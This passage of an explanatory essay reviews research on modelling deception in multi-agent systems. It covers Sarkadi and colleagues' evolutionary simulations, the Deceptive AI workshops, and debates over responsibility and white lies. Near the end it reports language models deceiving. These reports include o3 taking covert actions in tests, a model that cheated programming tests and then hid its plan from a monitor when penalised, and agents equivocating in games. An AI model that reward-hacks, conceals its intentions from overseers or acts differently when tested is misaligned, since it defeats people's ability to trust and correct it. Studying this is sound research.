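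Under strong learning, an agent responds even to a gap of 0.0002, so no hybrid copies the lone cooperator. Under weak learning, the gap hardly affects an agent's choice. With the logistic rule usual in such models, a hybrid that compared itself with the lone cooperator would copy it about 45% of the time, and the second cooperator would soon appear. Larger gaps have the same effect in both conditions, because even under weak learning an agent would almost certainly copy a strategy that earned 0.01 more. This would explain why the two conditions gave almost identical results in the other five games.

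If the code follows the formulas, the 77% result depends on the tax and the cost of a check both being 0.5. With a tax of 0.49, the lone cooperator would be ahead, and strong learning would help cooperators replace the hybrids. Sarkadi and colleagues found that a higher tax favours peer hybrids, which fits this account.

### From the simulation to advice on regulation

Sarkadi and colleagues describe the study as "a proof of principle", and also use it to advise societies to avoid centralised systems for regulating public knowledge. They recommend decentralised systems in which agents can investigate one another and punish deceivers and defectors case by case. The simulation supports this advice much less than the headline figures suggest.

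Under "centralised" punishment here, a pool-punisher loses 0.7 in every game. Under "decentralised" punishment, a peer-punisher loses about 0.03 for each defector in the population, which is less than a pool-punisher loses unless there are at least 25 defectors. Both kinds of punishment harm a defector equally. The centralised version has none of the advantages that a real regulator might have, such as checking a source once and publishing the result for everyone. Real institutions also mix the two, as when a court hears a case that one citizen brings against another.

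Central punishment had already lost in the first game, with pool-punishers at zero before any deceivers were added. Sarkadi and colleagues had adapted that game from a 2010 model by Karl Sigmund and colleagues, in which central punishment prevailed when the pool could also punish contributors who didn't help pay for it. The 2021 version replaces that power with the fixed tax.

The failure of pool hybrids in game 5 also depends on the chosen numbers. A pool hybrid pays 1 for its contribution and 0.7 for its fee, or 1.7 in total. A lone deceiver among 99 pool hybrids pays 1.6, so it does better even when everyone else is policing it. A heavier punishment would reverse that, but plain cooperators, who don't pay the fee, would still earn more than pool hybrids and replace them. This is probably why Sarkadi and colleagues had to raise the punishment for deception above 800, a thousand times its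 normal value, before cooperation in this game began to recover.

They did not calibrate any of this to data, but they suggest doing so in future work. They point to evidence that a few people tell most of the lies in face-to-face conversation, whereas every deceiver in the simulation has the same skill.

Two other simplifications matter for a model of knowledge. A deceiver does no more damage to the pool than a defector who contributes nothing, but a false report can be worse than no report, so deception may be more harmful than the model suggests. Interrogators also never punish an honest agent, so policing may work less well than it appears to. Sarkadi and colleagues acknowledge that suspicion can go wrong, recalling the unintended deception of 2019 and retelling how Othello took Desdemona's distress at his accusations as proof of her guilt. Their simulation leaves out such mistakes. A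 population in which 74 out of 100 agents investigate and punish the others would look less attractive if some of those 74 punished honest agents.

Their main real-world example is Silk Road, an online drug market whose users could check a seller's record on public forums and earn rewards for exposing bad vendors. This shows that peer review can make information more reliable. Silk Road is a poor example of decentralised government, though, because a single administrator ran the site and controlled the escrow system that held buyers' payments. As Sarkadi and colleagues acknowledge, the reliable information also helped make Silk Road the leading platform for dealing drugs.

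Their other example is WT.Social, a social network that Jimmy Wales, the founder of Wikipedia, started after his news site WikiTribune failed to build a community. Its users could take down material that broke the network's standards. Sarkadi and colleagues describe what the design was meant to achieve but offer no evidence that it reduced falsehoods. Letting users remove each other's posts also lets deceivers remove true ones.

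The simulation supports the narrower claim that a system rewards false contributions if it punishes people for contributing nothing but never checks what others contribute. This applies to both central and decentralised systems.

### Later models, 2023–2026

The 2021 deceivers have a skill level but no theory of mind. Sarkadi brought theory of mind back in *An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind* (2023), which he wrote alone. In its Evolutionary Deception Game, deceivers compete with investigators, and their theories of mind are nested to different levels. Sarkadi found that investigators must be one level above deceivers to dominate them. Deceivers can respond by moving up a level, which ends the investigators' advantage and produces a cycle.

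Nitay Alon, Joseph Barnby, Sarkadi and others proposed a possible defence for agents that can't reason at the deceiver's level in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (2024). Such an agent can't correctly infer what the deceiver intends, but it can notice that the deceiver's behaviour is anomalous. For example, a buyer who can't follow a dealer's scheme might still notice that no honest dealer would act this way.

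Song, Sarkadi and Han (2026), in *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception*, studied the effect of adding agents that never change their strategy. They used a game that Sarkadi and Peter Lewis published in 2024, with deceivers, truth-tellers and investigators. At the settings they studied, deceivers do better than truth-tellers, investigators do better than deceivers, and truth-tellers do better than investigators because checking lowers an investigator's payoff. A population of 900 agents tends to cycle through the three strategies.

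Adding permanent truth-tellers increased the share of deceivers, because the truth-tellers never retaliated and so were ideal victims. On a grid where each agent has four neighbours, deceivers made up about 85% of the remaining agents when 13% of the population were permanent truth-tellers. Permanent investigators had the opposite effect. With 29% of them on the same grid, truth-tellers made up about 66% of the remaining agents. Both effects weakened at higher percentages. In networks where a few agents have many connections, permanent agents making up 1% or 2% of the population were enough to produce the strongest effect.

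The peer hybrids of 2021 had a similar weakness. In both models, honest agents who leave the checking to others earn more than those who check, which allows deceivers to spread. Song and colleagues avoid this by adding investigators who keep investigating however little they earn. That is plausible for software that a platform pays for, but such a platform would be a kind of central authority. Their investigators, like the 2021 interrogators, also never make mistakes.

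Summarising the earlier work, Song and colleagues also report that defences against deception can succeed where agents care only about their own payoffs. But if agents want to do better than others, even if this lowers their own payoffs, deception becomes the best strategy and probably no investigator can deter it.

Language models now allow a test in which nobody writes the strategies in advance. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), researchers let language-model agents evolve while competing through bids, and sorted the agents' written reflections by intent. Without evolution aimed at deception, agents running on Gemini explicitly decided to lie in 80% of turns, and those running on Qwen in 60%. This fits the 2021 finding that deception spreads under competition, and suggests that the lies were deliberate, provided the reflections match how the agents actually chose their bids. The result does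 not show whether peer hybrids would do better than a central regulator against such agents.

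## The Deceptive AI workshops and views on risks and uses, 2020–2026

Sarkadi and McBurney also helped organise two workshops on whether anyone should build deceptive agents and who would be responsible for what the agents did. The first took place on 30 August 2020 alongside the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence (ECAI), and moved online from Santiago de Compostela because of the pandemic. The International Workshop on Deceptive AI's *Organisers* (2020) lists 34 people, headed by Sarkadi, McBurney, Liz Sonenberg of the University of Melbourne and Iyad Rahwan. The others include philosophers, computer scientists and two staff of the Defense Innovation Unit, part of the US Department of Defense.

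The programme had an invited talk by the logician Hans van Ditmarsch and a panel on how to hold deceptive machines accountable. The panellists were Alistair Isaac, a philosopher at Edinburgh, and Heather Roff, who works on the ethics of military technology. McBurney forwarded Sarkadi's announcement of the programme to a mailing list for agent researchers in a post titled *1st International Workshop on Deceptive AI* (2020), adding only an apology for multiple postings. The workshop's statement of purpose is unsigned, so it is much better evidence of what the organisers were willing to publish together than of McBurney's personal opinions.

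McBurney's role is less clear in the second workshop, which ran online on 19 August 2021 with the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). IJCAI's *Workshops* (2021) lists six organisers: Peta Masters, Sarkadi, Ben Wright, McBurney, Rahwan and Sonenberg. The call for papers, EasyChair's *DeceptAI2021* (2021), lists only Masters, Sarkadi and Wright as the organising committee, so those three probably did most of the work.

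By then the organisers were calling the event the Deceptive AI workshop series, and they set aside much of the day for discussion. One panel debated whether designers could establish best practice for building and deploying deceptive agents. Debating that question more or less means accepting that some will be deployed. The call for papers had been more open and included the question "Why should or shouldn't we engineer or model deceptive machines?"

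Another panel, which included Sarkadi, asked whether models of deception are meant to represent it, predict it (by profiling liars, for example) or detect it. Of the models McBurney worked on, the 2019 model of a car dealer represents how a deceiver might reason, and the 2021 simulation predicts which strategies will spread if the assumed costs are right. Neither can detect lies in a real conversation.

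### Two papers from the proceedings

McBurney was one of the four editors of *Deceptive AI* (Sarkadi, Wright and colleagues, 2021), which collects papers from both workshops. The 179-page volume contains 12 of the 16 papers submitted, grouped into conceptual frameworks, agent-based approaches, logic-based approaches and machine learning.

In one of the machine-learning papers, *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022) trained agents to mislead each other. They built a game like Werewolf, where players have to cooperate without knowing who is on their side. The agents learned by reinforcement, repeating whatever earned them reward, and some received an extra reward for actions that misled other agents about their role.

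The method assumes that an observer works out an agent's role *r* from its action *a* by Bayes' rule:

$$P(r \mid a) = \frac{P(a \mid r)\,P(r)}{\sum_{r'} P(a \mid r')\,P(r')}$$

Suppose an observer thinks an agent is equally likely to be a rescuer or a saboteur, and then sees it make a move that rescuers make three times as often as saboteurs. The probability that it is a saboteur falls from 1/2 to 1/4. If it is a saboteur, it has earned some of the extra reward without saying anything. Aitchison and colleagues found that agents trained this way deceived the others and also did better at the game.

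These agents fall between Donald, whose programmers wrote the rules for deceiving, and a sales program that learns that the word "safe" sells cars. They learn which actions mislead, but their designers put an estimate of other agents' beliefs into the reward and made misleading part of the goal. The experiment shows that agents can learn to deceive when rewarded for it, but it can't show whether they would learn to do so without that reward.

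*Influencing Choices by Changing Beliefs* (Bonnet, Leturc and colleagues, 2021) presents a logic for cases where one agent changes what another does. In the paper's example, John has back pain, and a bot on a medical website tells him that a drug will cure it without causing dependency, although the bot knows the drug is addictive. John buys the drug and takes it until his wife Ann learns of the danger and removes the pills.

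Both the bot and Ann influence John, but only the bot does it through his beliefs. Bonnet and colleagues call that persuasion, and call Ann's method, which removes one of John's options, regimentation. They define belief in terms of knowledge:

$$B_i\varphi = K_i(\mathrm{plaus}_i \to \varphi)$$

Agent *i* believes φ if φ holds in every course of events that *i* can't rule out and also finds plausible. So John can believe that the drug is safe even if he can't rule out addiction, as long as addiction seems implausible to him. The 2019 model didn't allow for this, since Ivan stored either the dealer's answer or its opposite.

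Bonnet and colleagues hope that the logic will help regulators identify the online interactions that need limits, but a simplification makes it less useful for this. Each agent has one thing it likes and one it dislikes. An outcome is good if the agent gets the first and avoids the second, bad if it does neither, and neutral otherwise. Suppose that John likes being free of pain and dislikes being addicted, and that the drug does stop his pain. If he takes it, he will be comfortable but addicted, and if he doesn't, he will be in pain but not addicted. Both outcomes are neutral. The logic can therefore express that the bot deceived John, but not that the deception left him worse off, which a regulator would presumably also want to know.

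### When deception might be useful

McBurney organised a half-day event on the uses of deception before he published any models of it. He ran it at Imperial College with William Nash, of the physics department at King's. Imperial College London's *Half-Day Workshop on Lies and Deception* describes the event as part of a larger workshop but gives no date. The Logic List's *Argumentation, Rationality and Decision* (2014) dates the larger workshop to 18–19 September 2014. The provisional programme had talks on internet deception, homeopathy, military deterrence, politics and, from a member of a theatre company, the art of deception.

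The announcement gives three kinds of case in which deception may be needed: clinical trials, where patients and even clinicians must be deceived about who is getting a placebo; negotiations, where negotiators may have to deceive their opponents about their valuations, aims or budgets; and public policy, where governments may have to mislead the public to prevent bank runs or fuel shortages. These examples concern what a trial, a negotiation or a policy needs in order to work. The announcement doesn't say that governments ought to mislead people, and the stated aim was to share experiences and raise questions.

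The placebo example is the weakest. The 2019 definition of deception requires an intention to make someone believe something false. In an ordinary blinded trial, patients agree in advance not to know which pill they will get, and the researchers can withhold that fact without intending to make anyone believe something false. It would be different if a doctor gave a patient a placebo and called it a drug.

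Negotiation includes both concealment and lying. The sellers in McBurney's 2003 protocol concealed their floor prices. A seller who says "I can't go below $18,000" when it could is lying. Whether negotiators need to lie as well as conceal depends partly on whether the other side expects them to lie.

The bank run is the hardest case to classify. If depositors think a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. If a minister calls the bank sound and everyone believes it, the bank may survive, which would make the statement true. A minister who expects to be believed may not think the statement is false. But reassurance only works while people trust ministers, so a government caught giving false reassurance will find the next run harder to stop.

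Other people connected with the workshops had already made more general arguments for deceptive machines. Cristiano Castelfranchi, a cognitive scientist who was on the 2020 list, argued in *Artificial Liars* (2000) that computers would inevitably deceive people and each other, sometimes for the benefit of the person deceived. Isaac and Will Bridewell argued in *White Lies on Silver Tongues* (2017) that robots need to be able to deceive. They say a robot working among people has to notice when somebody is misleading it, so it must be able to represent an ulterior motive, a hidden goal that overrides the normal expectation of honesty. A robot that can represent such motives can also have them, and could tell a white lie. In their view, whether a deception is right or wrong depends on the motive behind it.

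Detecting deception is a good reason to give robots a model of how deceivers think, but it does not by itself justify letting them deceive, because a robot could use the model only to interpret what other people say. The case for letting robots deceive depends on the value of white lies, and it is difficult for outsiders to check the motive behind those. A hospital robot might tell a patient that a test result is nothing to worry about to spare them a bad night, or because a worried patient takes up the nurses' time, and the patient would hear the same words in both cases.

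### Tools, agents and responsibility

The 2020 organisers were more worried about deceptive machines than the 2014 announcement might suggest. DeceptECAI's *1st International Workshop on Deceptive AI @ECAI2020* (2020) distinguished AI tools, which human deceivers use, from agents that deceive for their own reasons. The organisers counted deepfakes, troll bots and OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 among the deceptive machines then appearing, but thought AI was still mainly a tool that people used. They traced the idea of an autonomous deceiver to Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game, in which one player tries to make an interrogator misidentify the players.

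The organisers forecast that agents might one day exploit human societies "in order to extract rewards". For instance, an agent might trick people into voting for some entity because it considers that a necessary step towards another goal. The organisers also expected the distinction between tools and agents to fade, which would make it harder to find out who was behind a piece of fake news, prevent such deception, or hold anyone responsible.

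Sarkadi had written in 2018 that tools for mental manipulation might become autonomous, and that he wanted to understand both the risks and the benefits of deceptive agents. The organisers' account of responsibility adds that a tool has an obvious user to blame, while an autonomous agent may not. If a car dealer writes a lie and has a program send it to a thousand buyers, the dealer is the liar. If the dealer tells an agent to sell more cars and the agent comes up with the lie, both the dealer and the developer can say they never asked for it.

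Roff, one of the 2020 panellists, had argued in IEEE Spectrum's *AI Deception When Your AI Learns to Lie* that agents can learn to hide resources or give false information without understanding what deception is. If intention isn't required either, she wrote, existing agents can already deceive in many ways. This conflicts with the 2019 definition, under which an agent without a theory of mind can't deceive. Roff's view suits accountability better in one respect, because a buyer with an unsafe BMW has been harmed whether or not the seller's software had a model of the buyer's mind. A rule that depended on such a model would also reward companies for building agents whose reasoning nobody can inspect.

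Intention still matters for deciding what to fix, and perhaps for how severe a penalty should be. But the owner's conduct may be what counts. Unlike the simulated agents of 2021, a car dealer's software won't respond to a fine unless the dealer pays it and then changes the software.

Courts can hold an owner liable without deciding whether a program has intentions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot had wrongly told a passenger they could claim a bereavement fare after travelling. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a tribunal in British Columbia disagreed and ordered the airline to pay. The case involved negligence rather than deliberate deception, and the passenger knew whose chatbot it was, so it is less helpful for the organisers' example of fake news, where the victims may never find out who runs the agent.

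### Using the same abilities to investigate

Sarkadi, Rutherford, McBurney and others proposed in their 2021 paper that agents able to understand deception could act as editors and investigators of shared knowledge. They conceded that such agents would also be better able to deceive.

The objection is more serious for some of the investigator's tasks than for others. If a dealer claims that a BMW is safe and there is an inspection certificate, the investigator can compare the two without a theory of mind. Much of an editor's work is like this. But if the dealer says only that the car has had one careful owner, which is true, the investigator has to work out what a buyer will conclude and whether the dealer wants them to conclude it. Donald made almost the same calculation in 2019 when he chose his answer. Someone with a copy of this investigator could use it to find the true statement that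 would best sell an unsafe car.

The transcripts of deceptive play that Saad and colleagues used to train their Avalon detector could presumably help train a deceiver too. This risk is a reason to use simple fact-checking where it is enough, and to be careful about who gets copies of anything more capable. It isn't a decisive argument against investigators, since people who want to deceive can already use general-purpose language models, and a platform could restrict its investigator to giving verdicts and evidence.

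### The 2020 forecast and later language models

The organisers hedged their forecast with "may" and "when/if" and gave no date, so no finding so far could refute it. Recent evidence does bear on parts of it, most clearly on deception that nobody asked for. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Bronson Schoen and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI tested models for covert actions, such as deliberately withholding or distorting task-relevant information. OpenAI's o3 took such actions in 13% of tests. Training against them reduced the figure to 0.4%, but some of the improvement came from the trained models recognising more often that they were being tested.

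A second OpenAI experiment is closer to the organisers' idea of agents that deceive to extract rewards. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues trained a model on programming tasks, where it learned to cheat the automatic tests and often wrote in its reasoning that it planned to. When they penalised it for writing this, it kept cheating but stopped mentioning the plan. This is on a much smaller scale than manipulating an election, but the model did hide its intentions from an overseer because this earned it the reward.

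*AI Deception* (2025), a survey, describes this as a general dilemma in which measures against deception act as selection pressures and so produce deception that is harder to detect. Sarkadi's 2023 model of deceivers and investigators had a similar cycle. Schoen and colleagues' results are a partial counterexample, because the training greatly reduced covert actions in their tests. It is uncertain how much of this reduction carries over to ordinary use, since the models were better at spotting tests.

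Language models also deceive in ways that a search for false statements would miss. In 1,100 games of Among Us, where hidden impostors try to avoid being voted out, agents running on language models mostly equivocated instead of lying outright. They equivocated more under social pressure, but it rarely helped them win. This fits Sarkadi's emphasis since 2018 on misleading without saying anything false. However, games are limited evidence because the rules call for deception and the models were probably trained on many strategy guides.

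None of these agents deceived for reasons wholly its own. The programming agent cheated to earn a reward that its trainers had set, and the impostors had been given their role. In that sense the forecast hasn't come true. But it is already hard to distinguish tools from agents, because a person can now set a goal without choosing, or even knowing about, the deception used to reach it.

Sarkadi has since continued with this problem on his own. In *Deception Analysis with Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that AI-enabled deception is wearing away trust in societies where people and machines interact, and that there is still no computational theory to explain its role. He proposes to develop DAMAS, a framework for modelling and analysing deception with multi-agent systems that draws on computer science, philosophy, psychology, ethics and intelligence analysis. The claim about trust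 needs evidence that agent models can't supply by themselves, since people may trust less for many reasons. The models could help with the narrower question of how much deception it takes before people start to disbelieve honest sources too. The sceptical car buyer of 2019, who rejected a true answer, is a very small example of this.
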